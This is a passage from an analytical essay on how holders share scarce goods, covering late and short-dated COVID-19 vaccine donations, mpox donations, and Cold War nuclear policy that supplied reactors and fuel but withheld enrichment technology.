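At the end of 2021, 8.5% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose, compared with 76–78% in high- and upper-middle-income countries. The United States had delivered 43% of its pledge, France 37%, Canada 31% and the United Kingdom 22%. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered what they had promised for the year. Some governments claimed to have kept their pledges because they counted doses that COVAX had accepted, although these could take months to arrive.

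Many of the late doses arrived as a new variant was spreading. According to *Public health round-up* (2022), a news column in WHO's journal, WHO classified Omicron as a variant of concern on 26 November 2021, and 57 countries had reported cases by 7 December. Like donors' own citizens, recipients got a vaccine designed for the original virus, but many had less time to benefit from their first dose before the virus changed.

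The British government told its citizens that the doses it was donating were not needed at home. Donors' wish to meet their own needs first explains that statement and most of the timing of the donations. It less obviously explains the American stock of AstraZeneca vaccine. US regulators never authorised that vaccine for domestic use, but de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng report that the government stockpiled it.

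The government may have kept the AstraZeneca doses as insurance. Early in 2021, it could not be certain that its other suppliers would deliver, and if they had failed, regulators might have authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine. But the doses' value as insurance fell as deliveries of the other vaccines rose, while recipients could have used them straight away. A holder can therefore keep something it has never used and still believe that it is acting on its own needs.

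When India's own need for vaccines rose, its government banned exports so that the Serum Institute of India would supply the country first. COVAX had expected the company to supply most of its AstraZeneca vaccine. A government can block purchased doses as well as donated ones when its own country needs them, even if the buyer already has a contract.

China only partly fits this pattern. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng cite estimates that it exported about a billion doses in 2021, a third of what it made, while also vaccinating its own population. It donated only 82.7 million doses and sold most of the rest, including some to COVAX. China had relatively few infections then, so waiting for doses may have harmed it less than it would have harmed other producers. Still, judging holders only by their donations overlooks the large number of doses that China exported early.

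The pursuit of influence affected where donors sent doses. Russia, India and China gave none through COVAX and favoured neighbours or allies. Portugal sent 36% of its donations directly to former colonies. All the doses Spain gave through COVAX before mid-November went to Latin America. A report in *The Lancet*, using figures from Gavi, found that donors had earmarked 75% of doses donated to COVAX by October 2021. COVAX did not answer the researchers' questions about this, and its own reviewers warned that earmarking complicated their decisions and endangered equity.

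A donor that chooses the recipient gets more goodwill for each dose, which raises *g*, its gain from giving. COVAX may therefore have tolerated earmarks, since a strict ban might have led donors to send more doses directly to recipient countries. Allowing earmarks could increase the total number of doses donated but leave fewer for countries without powerful allies.

### The expiry clock

A vaccine's expiry date is set at the factory, and every later step uses up some of the remaining time. If the manufacturer ships directly to the recipient, as COVAX wanted, transport and paperwork take some weeks. If the dose goes to the donor first, it may sit in a warehouse while the government decides whether it is surplus. Once the donor offers it, COVAX has to allocate it and the recipient has to decide whether it can use it. After the flight, the dose passes through customs, a national cold store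 and regional stores before reaching a clinic, which needs staff and the right syringes on the same day.

Suppose again that a dose has an invented shelf life of 26 weeks. If the donor keeps it for 12 weeks and agreements and transport take 5, it arrives with 9 weeks left, one fewer than the 10 that COVAX and its African partners requested. If the recipient needs 4 weeks to get it to clinics, the clinics have 5 weeks to use it. They would have had 11 if the donor had released it 6 weeks earlier. Each week the donor keeps the dose leaves the clinics one week less to use it, because the other steps take the same time.

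Short-dated doses are also awkward for a two-dose vaccine. WHO recommended 8 to 12 weeks between doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, so someone who received a first dose from the shipment in this example would need a second from another shipment, and the clinic might not know whether one was coming.

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that two-thirds of donated doses had less than three months of shelf life remaining. Three months is about 13 weeks, so some of those doses would have met the ten-week standard, and the number that fell short cannot be worked out from this figure. Still, recipients often had to distribute vaccine quickly through health systems that were already stretched. They also had little warning, and COVAX and its African partners complained in a joint statement on 29 November 2021 that this made it hard to plan campaigns.

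In January 2022 a UNICEF official told members of the European Parliament that poorer countries had refused more than 100 million doses in December 2021, mainly because the doses were close to expiry. UNICEF said that about 15.5 million of these were reported destroyed. The two numbers differ so much partly because a dose that one country refuses can go to another, and several countries can refuse the same batch.

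Nigeria accepted many short-dated doses and could not use all of them. In December 2021 its officials publicly destroyed just over a million expired AstraZeneca doses, some of which had reportedly arrived only four to six weeks before expiry. But the health minister said the country had used most of the more than 10 million short-dated doses it had received. Vaccine that arrives late can still do a lot of good, and a ban on all short-dated shipments would have denied Nigeria most of that benefit.

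Critics called such donations "vaccine dumping". De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng report the complaint that donors were shifting the blame for waste, because doses that would have expired in a rich country's warehouse expired in a poor country's instead. A donor can also count the doses toward its total even if they are never used. Counting only doses that arrive with a minimum remaining life would weaken the incentive to donate doses close to expiry, and the ten-week standard would be a natural threshold. That standard took effect from January 2022, but only as a request, and COVAX had already asked for early and predictable donations a year before with little success.

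Some of the waste had other causes, such as recipients' limited cold storage. David Malpass, then president of the World Bank, said that the lack of predictable donations made it hard to help countries expand their storage or even have the right needles ready. But limited storage doesn't explain well why donors gave so little in early 2021, when very little vaccine was reaching poor countries and Berkley was complaining of scarcity. Storage became a more serious constraint late in the year, when a large part of the supply arrived within a few weeks because donors had delayed. A country that could have handled ten million doses over six months may be unable to handle them in one month.

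### Contracts, liability and boosters

Some governments that wanted to donate earlier could not easily do so. *Vanity Fair* obtained the US government's contracts with Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which barred it from using the vaccines outside the United States. The vaccine makers wanted to know who would pay if a citizen of a recipient country suffered a serious side effect, and the parties had to renegotiate the contracts before doses could go abroad.

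COVAX had anticipated the liability problem and offered a compensation scheme, but it covered only doses that came straight from the factory, not those a donor had already received. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng give this as part of the reason some governments donated directly rather than through COVAX. Holding doses at home therefore used up shelf life and also removed the legal protection that would have made them easier to share.

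The European Union's talks with Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson lasted eight months, and Moderna did not agree until mid-November 2021 to terms under which the EU could donate 70 million doses through COVAX. In October, Germany had complained to the EU that vaccine makers were creating bureaucratic, logistical and legal problems for countries trying to donate surplus doses. The donors had already decided to give, so the companies caused at least part of the delay.

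In late 2021 a health minister could truthfully say that the contract was a legal obstacle to donating doses, though governments had signed those contracts. *Vanity Fair* cited officials who said that manufacturers had refused to negotiate the clause, while de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng describe the government as complicit because it accepted the restriction to secure good terms for domestic supply. If they are right, the government chose the delay in 2020, when it decided what to bargain for.

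The European Commission had said in 2020 that its contract with Moderna would let member states donate vaccine to poorer countries, but this turned out to apply to direct donations and not to those made through COVAX. Legal obstacles therefore explain why countries donated directly rather than through COVAX better than they explain why so few doses were donated early on. Some of these obstacles would have affected direct donations too, and the contracts are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot precisely separate the effect on the choice of channel from the effect on the total.

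Manufacturers had their own reasons to prefer donations by governments. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng argue that instead of selling a dose to COVAX at cost, a company can sell it at full price to a rich country, which then donates it. Donations also weakened the case for suspending patents by supporting the industry's claim that the world was making enough vaccine and only needed to redistribute it. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng found no manufacturer that had donated doses to COVAX, although manufacturers had been the first to deliver in 2009. The companies clearly had a financial interest, but the argument about their motives is an inference.

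Donors had another reason to wait because, for much of 2021, no health ministry knew whether or when its population would need a third dose. Under the stock rule, that uncertainty alone justifies a large reserve. In September, Tedros asked governments to hold off on boosters until at least the end of the year so that every country could vaccinate 40% of its people. He was in effect asking them to stop treating a possible third dose at home as more urgent than a first dose abroad.

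But uncertainty about boosters does not easily explain the size of the reserves. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng expected rich countries to accumulate enormous surpluses in the first half of 2022 even if they donated every dose they had pledged. Booster uncertainty also does not easily explain why donations surged at the end of 2021, when Omicron had just given donors a new reason to want boosters. The surge may reflect decisions that governments had made months earlier. If so, the date a shipment arrives is a poor guide to when the donor decided it could spare the doses.

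### Doses bought for donation

The donation from the United States, the largest donor, is the strongest evidence against the claim that donors gave only leftovers. Beginning in June 2021, the Biden administration agreed to buy a billion Pfizer doses for COVAX at cost, 700 million of which were to count as an American donation. These doses were new purchases of a vaccine that Americans were still using. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng write that such purchases made up the vast majority of the American donation, whereas other donors mostly redistributed surplus.

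The donated doses were the same generation of vaccine as the donor's own, and they had not spent months in an American warehouse. The strong form of the claim, that holders share only what they no longer need, is therefore false for a large part of the COVID-19 donations.

The weak form of the claim has more support. The government announced the purchase when vaccination in the United States had slowed because many people did not want the vaccine, and the purchase did not reduce the country's own supply. Earlier in the year, the government had used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, and virtually no American vaccine went abroad. The donation also kept American factories busy and gave the government a reserve, because the same law would let it redirect the Pfizer doses to Americans in an emergency.

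The doses were still just as useful to the people who received them, but recipient countries could not rely on getting them when they might need them most, such as when a more dangerous variant also threatened the United States. These countries also did not gain the ability to make the vaccine, so they would still depend on the donor next time. The purchase therefore did very little to help them carry on if the donor cut them off.

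### What the delay cost in lives

No one can observe how many people would have lived if donors had given earlier, but several groups have modelled a more equal distribution. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted a transmission model to deaths in 185 countries, then ran it without vaccines to see how many more people would have died. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year (95% interval 13.7 to 15.9 million) based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million (19.1 to 20.4 million) based on excess deaths, which include many that nobody recorded as COVID-19.

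They also estimated that vaccination would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries (42% to 49%) if those countries had reached COVAX's 20% coverage target by the end of 2021, and 111% more (105% to 118%) if they had reached WHO's 40% target. Meeting the 40% target in every country that missed it would have saved about 600,000 lives.

Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) reached a higher figure in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*. Their model of 152 countries suggested that more equal sharing could have saved more than a million lives in 2021. If rich countries had also kept restrictions in place for longer, the number might have reached 3.8 million. The restrictions matter because a country that gives away vaccine and reopens at the usual time exposes more of its own people to the virus.

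These models estimate the deaths caused by unequal vaccination, and late donations were only one reason vaccination was unequal. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply before the question of donating it arose, India stopped its exports, and some people in every country refused the vaccine. The calculations also assume that poorer countries could have administered the extra doses in time. Late sharing probably caused a substantial number of deaths, but it would be wrong to attribute all 600,000 or a million to it. The statistical intervals do not cover this uncertainty, because they describe how well each model fits under its own assumptions.

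### Mpox donations since 2024

Donors could have acted differently with mpox, a disease related to smallpox. During the international outbreak of 2022, the United States and European countries vaccinated people at high risk. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the disease had circulated for decades, did not receive its first shipment until 5 September 2024, about two years later. That shipment of about 99,000 doses from the European Union arrived three weeks after WHO had declared a second international emergency.

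Regulation explains some of the delay. Congolese authorities approved the vaccine only in mid-2024, and WHO prequalification, which international buyers often rely on, came only that September. Demand in rich countries had also fallen since 2022, so the donations came when the holders' immediate need was low. Governments still kept much of their stock in case of a smallpox attack, a need that a decline in mpox cases would not remove.

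Short shelf life became a problem again. The United States had promised about a million doses in September 2024. In July 2025, officials at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention told *Politico* that about 91,000 of these had arrived and that only about 220,000 more still had enough shelf life to ship. They wanted at least six months of shelf life, compared with the ten weeks requested for COVID-19 vaccine. The Trump administration had frozen much of American foreign aid in the meantime, so a change in policy may explain the shortfall better than reluctance to part with the doses.

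In August 2024 Spain offered 500,000 doses, about a fifth of its stock, and urged the rest of the European Union to give a similar share. Gavi arranged to buy another 500,000 doses directly from the manufacturer, a purchase that did not depend on any government declaring a surplus. It could do so because rich countries were no longer competing for the vaccine when the emergency came.

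## Nuclear reactors and fuel shared while enrichment was withheld

Vaccine donors gave away doses but kept the ability to make them, and American nuclear law deliberately made the same distinction. From 1954 the United States offered other countries reactors, training and fuel, but kept secret the enrichment process used to make the fuel. Its own need explains little of this secrecy, because it had more enrichment capacity than its military required. The other two reasons, relative position and danger, are unusually hard to separate here, because a plant that frees a country from its fuel supplier can also enrich uranium for a bomb.

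### What reactors and enrichment plants do

A reactor splits uranium atoms in a controlled chain reaction, which releases heat and neutrons. A research reactor mainly supplies neutrons, which scientists use to test materials and make radioactive isotopes for hospitals and laboratories. A power reactor is much larger, and its heat makes steam that drives a turbine to generate electricity.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Some reactors run on natural uranium, but most power reactors need fuel with about 3–5% uranium-235. Enrichment plants make this fuel, so a country that can enrich uranium doesn't have to buy it abroad.

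A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also keep enriching it. The official line between low and highly enriched uranium is 20%, which *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) calls an important point on the way to weapons-grade material, usually above 90%. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* notes that getting such material is widely regarded as the hardest part of building a bomb.

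The step from 4% to 90% is shorter than it sounds, because most of the effort goes into removing the first, very abundant uranium-238. Engineers measure this effort in units of separative work. A plant that turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* of product and *W* of waste does

work = *P* × V(*p*) + *W* × V(*w*) − *F* × V(*f*),

where *p*, *w* and *f* are the proportions of uranium-235 in each, and V(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) ln[(1 − *x*)/*x*]. If the feed is natural uranium and the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, the plant does about 132 units of work for each kilogram of uranium-235 in 4% fuel, 192 in 20% uranium and 214 in 90% uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already had about three-fifths of the work that a bomb needs, and 20% uranium has had about nine-tenths.

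A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of uranium fuel enriched to 4% a year, which takes roughly 105,000 units of enrichment work to produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, and producing that takes about 5,400 units. A plant that can fuel one reactor could therefore make material for about 20 bombs a year.

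Reactors are another route to a weapon. Their neutrons turn some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the spent fuel for use in bombs.

### What Atoms for Peace released

After the Second World War the United States at first tried to share almost nothing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off even Britain, America's wartime partner, and for several years the government also tried covertly to gain control of the world's uranium. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a 1983 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that this had no demonstrable effect on the Soviet weapons programme, which produced a bomb in 1949. Britain tested its own in 1952.

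President Eisenhower changed the policy with his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered American help to any country developing nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed controlled transfers of equipment, materials and know-how, subject to American inspection. According to SIPRI, the government implicitly accepted that it no longer mattered if the Soviet Union acquired the information, because the Soviets had already shown they could make both fission and thermonuclear weapons. Canada and Britain were also becoming commercial competitors, according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Both changes favoured sharing in the release inequality, because secrecy now protected less of a lead and an early offer could win customers and allies.

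The United States released a large amount of information, trained foreign scientists and sold research reactors. It signed agreements with countries as different as Japan, Sweden, Guatemala, Lebanon and Thailand. Within a few years, 12 countries had ordered 16 research reactors from six American manufacturers. The government leased them the enriched fuel. Its agreements required them to send the used fuel for reprocessing to the United States or to a plant it designated, so the recipients did not keep the plutonium.

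At first, the United States offered other countries weaker fuel than it used itself. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, it offered research reactors with fuel enriched to 20%, while its own research reactors typically ran on weapons-grade uranium, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). This looks like a deliberate gap in quality with an obvious safety purpose.

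By the end of the decade, however, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, was willing to supply highly enriched fuel for research reactors that used up to 8 kilograms of uranium-235, if the recipient accepted safeguards. Israel's American reactor, which started in 1960, was an "off-the-shelf" model. According to a U.S. Congress hearing record from the 1970s, reactors of this type typically used about 6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90–93%. Within a few years, the United States had gone from withholding the more dangerous fuel to supplying it, and in 2016 the National Academies were still studying how to remove such fuel from civilian use.

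### Isotopes for poorer countries

The historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin observes in *The Wretched Atom* that the United States offered to share civilian nuclear technology before anyone in the country had built a civilian nuclear power plant. This counts against the view that holders share only what they have finished with, because the United States did not yet have the technology it was offering.

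It is easy, however, to promise something that does not exist. Most poorer countries wanted electricity, but Hamblin argues that the United States and other nuclear powers steered them toward plant breeding, food irradiation and medicine, which used materials from reactors but did not require the recipient to have one. Critics at the time compared this to colonial trade, with one kind of atomic energy for white countries and another for everyone else.

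According to a review of the book in E-International Relations, Hamblin traces this policy to the 1940s, when the United States urged India, Brazil and Argentina to concentrate on farming and public health. The isotopes for such work were a by-product of American weapons production. Countries that used them would also be less likely to compete for uranium and monazite, two minerals the United States wanted for its weapons programme. If Hamblin is right, the isotopes were nearly pure surplus. Some gave recipients little advantage, since American agricultural researchers found no significant difference between X-rays and atomic sources in changing how plants grew.

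But the United States also had little to sell to a country that wanted cheap electricity. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a 1960 review of the programme for the National Security Council, acknowledged that nuclear power would struggle to compete with other fuels even in the United States. Selling such a plant to a poor country with a small electricity grid might not have helped it.

The United States treated Western Europe differently. It agreed with Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six European countries, to install about a million kilowatts of American-type power reactors there by the mid-1960s. A State Department progress report described the reactors as "of proven design". A later State Department report noted that a coal surplus had made Europe's need for them less urgent, but the programme went ahead. Europe's industry and grids made it a more suitable customer, but its political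 importance to the United States probably mattered too.

Recipients could sometimes get what they wanted elsewhere. Japan bought from Britain in 1957 after concluding that the United States did not intend to share power reactors. In the late 1960s, after China's first nuclear test, the United States came to see the danger of proliferation as a reason to share reactors as well as to withhold enrichment. According to the same review, Washington became more willing to supply power plants because it hoped that countries such as India and Iran would give up any thought of weapons in return.

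### An old reactor with a large effect

Canada's help to India shows that an older design can be more important than a newer one. In 1956 Canada agreed to help build a 40-megawatt research reactor, later known as CIRUS, at Trombay, near Mumbai. The United States supplied the heavy water that slows the neutrons. The designers based CIRUS on NRX, which had run at Canada's Chalk River laboratory since 1947. By the time CIRUS started in 1960, Canada had been running NRU, a newer and much more powerful research reactor, for more than two years.

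The delivery lag was thus 13 years and the generation gap was one. But Canada was still using the older design, and NRX ran into the early 1990s. Much of the lag came before the two countries had any agreement, and construction took several more years, so it would be hard to show that Canada deliberately caused much of it.

CIRUS was good at producing plutonium, and it ran on natural uranium, so India could make the fuel without an enrichment plant or a foreign supplier. Canada had obtained a promise of peaceful use but no international inspections. In 1974 India used plutonium from CIRUS in a nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada then cut off nuclear cooperation, but India kept running the reactor until 2010.

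This old design left a recipient better able to carry on after the holder cut it off than the newer reactors that needed American enriched uranium. The generation gap can therefore be a poor guide to how much power a shared item gives the recipient.

### Cheap fuel instead of a plant

Enrichment stayed secret under the 1954 act. According to SIPRI, American officials feared that a national enrichment plant would give a country direct access to weapons-grade uranium. They were also relying on other countries' dependence on American fuel to control how those countries used nuclear technology, and they realised that a national plant would end that dependence. A government that needed American fuel would have a reason to accept inspections.

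Dependence was therefore partly a means of preventing danger. Officials wanted both to keep the world safe and to preserve their leverage, and each aim served the other.

France tried hardest to avoid depending on the United States for enriched uranium. Late in 1954 it began talks with Britain about an enrichment plant like the one the British were completing at Capenhurst. The talks ended early in 1955 because the United States formally objected, citing a wartime agreement that barred Britain and the United States from passing nuclear information to other countries without each other's consent. France then proposed a joint European plant. The United States had excess enrichment capacity, so it could respond by offering Western Europe plentiful enriched uranium at a low price.

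Vaccine donors gave away surplus they could spare, whereas the United States used its surplus nuclear fuel to discourage recipients from building enrichment plants that would have made them independent. The offer was still valuable, because an enrichment plant was enormously expensive and a European country could now run reactors without one. The United States was generous in the amount of fuel it supplied, but the recipients made almost no progress towards independence.

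The United States had only delayed French enrichment. After another attempt at a joint plant with West Germany and Italy failed, France decided in 1960 to build its own at Pierrelatte. American officials strongly opposed the project and had hinted since 1958 that the United States might eventually supply France with uranium-235 for weapons. The plant began operating between 1964 and 1967, and its uranium went into France's first hydrogen bomb in 1968.

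Countries that relied on American fuel later found that the United States could change the terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities and to get American consent before reprocessing used fuel. Congress intended these conditions to apply to existing agreements too, and allowed two years for renegotiation. The conditions may have had a good purpose, but a country with its own enrichment plant could have refused them much more easily.

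### Why the centrifuge became secret

Both main enrichment methods start by turning uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force the gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are just under 1% lighter than the others, so they pass through a little more readily. The barrier in each stage can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most about 0.43%. Even in theory, a plant needs more than 400 stages to make 4% fuel and nearly 1,700 to make 90% uranium. The pumps use a huge amount of electricity.

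A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins very fast and throws the heavier molecules toward its wall, much as a dairy machine separates milk from cream. Each centrifuge handles little gas but separates it far better than a barrier does. Engineers connect many centrifuges in a "cascade", where each group passes slightly richer gas to the next.

The United States tried to stop the centrifuge from spreading even before it worked well. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three low-capacity machines from a firm in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation. The State Department opposed the sale as "contrary to U.S. interests", and the occupation authorities refused it. In *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, Burr (2015) points out that these machines would have needed many years to make enough uranium for a bomb. He found no record of the department's exact reasons but thinks it probably objected to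 almost any country acquiring even basic centrifuge technology.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist whom the Soviets had taken prisoner, helped them develop a better centrifuge that was shorter, simpler and reliable. After his release, the Atomic Energy Commission recruited him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960, so the United States obtained the design without Soviet agreement.

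In February 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to make weapons material with centrifuges, a country like Brazil six and a half, and one with little industry eight, along with foreign help. A small centrifuge plant would use about four megawatts of electricity, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for gaseous diffusion. It could also fit into a modest building that would be difficult to detect, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

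West Germany and the Netherlands were openly researching centrifuges, partly because they hoped to stop depending on American fuel. One commission official wrote that the Germans were, "if anything, enjoying a slight lead" over the United States. He expected centrifuges eventually to produce uranium-235 at roughly the price the United States charged. If the research stayed open, the commission would lose control of a dangerous technology and probably some customers.

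During 1960 and 1961 the American, British, West German and Dutch governments agreed to classify their centrifuge work. West Germany hesitated, because secret nuclear research might look like a weapons programme. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it was worth trying. The United States was asking other countries to keep their own inventions secret, which goes well beyond refusing to share its own. Late in 1966, according to Burr, 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with about 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons.

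In these internal documents, officials gave much more weight to the danger of sharing enrichment than we would expect if their motives were purely commercial. They were writing to each other in secret, so they had no need to disguise a trade policy as a safety policy. Still, they tended to notice dangers that coincided with a loss of influence, and the commission's staff liked the idea of joint research with the Germans and Dutch partly because it would increase American control.

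### The diffusion offer of 1971

The Europeans built centrifuges despite the secrecy. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty at Almelo in 1970 to pool their techniques, and created Urenco to sell enrichment services. They shared their newest method with each other because each had developed it independently and had something to contribute. Each also kept a veto over sensitive decisions, including transfers to other countries.

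At about the same time, the Soviet Union agreed to enrich uranium for France, which broke the American monopoly on supplying enrichment to the West. By October, according to Hansard (1971), the record of the British Parliament, the United States had told Britain it was prepared to hold exploratory talks on making its gaseous diffusion technology available for multinational plants abroad. It had refused to consider such an offer for years. The invitation included Britain, the European Communities and their members, Canada, Australia and Japan.

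The timing of the offer is what one would expect if the United States cared a great deal about its relative position. Once European customers could buy enrichment from Moscow and would soon have their own centrifuges, American secrecy no longer kept them dependent. A shared diffusion plant might at least have kept them using American technology. SIPRI reports that Europeans were very sceptical of the offer and that disagreements within the American government eventually ended it.

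Danger also explains why the offer was for diffusion. A diffusion plant is huge and uses so much power that a government could hardly hide one, but a small centrifuge plant might go unnoticed. So a careful holder would release diffusion first even if it had no commercial interests. The list of invited countries fits both explanations, since these were allies, and several could already enrich uranium or soon would.

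The United States also still used diffusion to enrich all of its uranium, in three plants, and had no commercial centrifuge plant to replace them. The offer therefore contradicts the strong form of the claim. It supports the narrower conclusion that holders become more willing to share a technology when secrecy stops protecting their position, even if they still need it.

The American government briefly considered sharing enrichment technology too. After India's test in 1974, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger promoted multinational fuel centres, and officials suggested that the United States might contribute both diffusion and centrifuge techniques. But worries about proliferation soon outweighed the gains, and in 1976 President Ford confirmed that the country would not export enrichment plants or their technology. The State Department's 1975 paper *Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Implications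 of Proposal to Have Next Enrichment Plants Built* states that the United States had never transferred classified enrichment technology except under an early arrangement with Britain, which had ended by then.

France acted similarly once it had enrichment technology. In 1973 it helped create Eurodif, whose diffusion plant at Tricastin, in France, was partly foreign-owned. By the early 1980s Italy held 17.5%, Belgium and Spain 11.1% each, and Iran 10%. These partners provided money and guaranteed demand, but the Congressional Research Service reports that France did not share the enrichment technology with them.

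### Countries that did share sensitive technology

The Soviet Union shared enrichment technology with China but withheld it from its other allies. In the late 1950s it helped China build a plant to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, the method its own main plants used. It ended its nuclear assistance in 1959, before the plant was complete. China finished the plant and used the uranium enriched there in its first bomb in 1964.

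The Soviet transfer of enrichment technology to China is a clear exception to the pattern of sharing reactors and withholding enrichment. The Soviet Union later cut China off and China carried on, so the transfer also passes the cut-off test. The Soviet government evidently regretted it. In 1983, SIPRI found no later Soviet exports of enrichment technology, and the Soviet Union required its socialist allies to return used fuel from the uranium it supplied.

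Some Western suppliers sold sensitive technology. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight reactors, along with plants for making fuel, enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. The package was unusually generous, but it left out the classified centrifuges that West Germany was developing with its Urenco partners. The enrichment plant would instead use an unclassified "jet nozzle" process, which separates isotopes by forcing gas around a tight curve.

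France meanwhile contracted to build reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan. The United States could not persuade the suppliers to cancel, so it pressed the customers instead. South Korea, which relied on the United States for its security, gave up its plant, and Taiwan gave up its option to buy one from France. Pakistan and Brazil refused. One country's refusal to sell had little effect when others were ready to, but that country could still block a sale if the buyer depended on it for something else.

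*Exporting the Bomb* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, examines why states give sensitive nuclear help. He defines this as help with designing or building weapons, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help with enrichment and reprocessing plants that could produce it. He compared pairs of potential suppliers and recipients between 1951 and 2000, including pairs in which the supplier gave nothing, so his results do not rest only on the well-known transfers.

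Kroenig found that strategic considerations explained the transfers better than commercial ones. A supplier was less likely to help a country it could use military force against, because that country's bomb would restrict the supplier's freedom of action. It was more likely to help a country that shared an enemy with it. Suppliers that depended less on a superpower for protection were also more likely to share, since they had less to fear from the superpower's disapproval. France's help to Israel and China's help to Pakistan fit this account well.

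In Kroenig's findings, concern for relative position sometimes favours sharing, because a supplier may gain from strengthening a recipient that mainly threatens the supplier's rival. But such transfers are very rare, so a few disputed cases could change the statistical results, and governments do not choose nuclear partners at random. The results are therefore good evidence that strategic interests matter, but weaker evidence of how much they matter.

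### New power reactors abroad

Four recent power reactor designs show no consistent delay in reaching foreign buyers. If suppliers sold only older technology, buyers would wait for a design to prove itself in the supplier's country and perhaps for a successor to replace it. The dates are for the first unit to supply electricity to the grid.

| Design | First at home | First abroad | Foreign start compared with home |
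|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 (United States) | 2023 | 2018, China | Almost five years earlier |
| EPR (France) | 2024 | 2018, China | About six and a half years earlier |
| VVER-1200 (Russia) | 2016 | 2020, Belarus | About four years later |
| Hualong One (China) | 2020 | 2021, Pakistan | About four months later |

Slow construction at home explains part of the gap for the AP1000 and EPR, but the companies also started building abroad first. Work on the first EPR began in Finland in 2005, two years before work on the French one, and China began building an AP1000 about four years before the United States did. Russia ran its design at home four years before Belarus did, but that difference could easily reflect when Belarus ordered and how long construction took.

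Reactor sales are very different from chip export limits, which keep the most advanced chips from some foreign buyers. A company with few orders at home needs foreign customers to pay for a new design, and a power reactor gives the buyer little military advantage over the supplier. Being the first customer is not always an advantage, because that customer bears the delays and faults of an untried design. Finland's EPR, for example, began supplying electricity more than a decade late.

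The strong form of the claim fails for these reactors because buyers received the newest product, and two got it before the supplier's own country did. Whether the weak form holds depends on the buyer. China already enriched uranium, so it could in principle fuel a foreign reactor itself, while Belarus could not. Westinghouse also transferred much of the AP1000 design to China, and Chinese companies have since developed their own versions.

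### Whether withholding enrichment was right

Suppliers gained influence by withholding enrichment, but they may still have been right to do it. Enriching uranium for ordinary fuel is the first three-fifths of the work of enriching it to weapons grade, and a country could complete the rest soon after deciding to build a bomb. Inspectors can detect forbidden activity at a plant, but detection helps only if other governments have time to act.

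The spread of the centrifuge also caused much of the harm that officials had predicted. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from Urenco's plant in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them, and parts bought through secret networks, to build its own plant. Khan's organisation later supplied Iran and North Korea, although Burr notes that historians disagree about how much this sped up Iran's nuclear programme.

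Cooperation between the Cold War rivals is further evidence that the danger was real. India's test and the West German and French sales alarmed the United States, which invited six other suppliers, including the Soviet Union, to meet in London in 1975. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted tighter limits on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, which France, West Germany and Japan resisted. The two superpowers were competing for influence nearly everywhere, and would hardly have cooperated if each had seen the other's restrictions as a commercial trick. But both already had the technology, so they also shared an interest in keeping others from getting it.

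The United States also accepted a restriction at home in 1977, when President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing of American reactor fuel because of the proliferation risk and asked other countries to do the same. Foreign critics replied that the United States was giving up little, since it had plenty of uranium and lagged behind Europe in the breeder reactors that would use the plutonium. They had a point, but a holder that gives up a technology itself is more believable when it cites danger than one that only denies the technology to others.

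It is less clear how much the secrecy achieved. Union Carbide's revised estimate in 1964 was that a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant from scratch, or five with some knowledge of American work. A country with moderate industry would need nine years, or about seven with that knowledge. By these estimates, secrecy would delay such countries by two or three years. It was more effective against countries with little industry, which could not develop centrifuges at all without outside help. SIPRI concludes that American secrecy delayed the spread of enrichment but did not stop it. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a think tank's count of 14 countries enriching uranium, nine of them with nuclear weapons.

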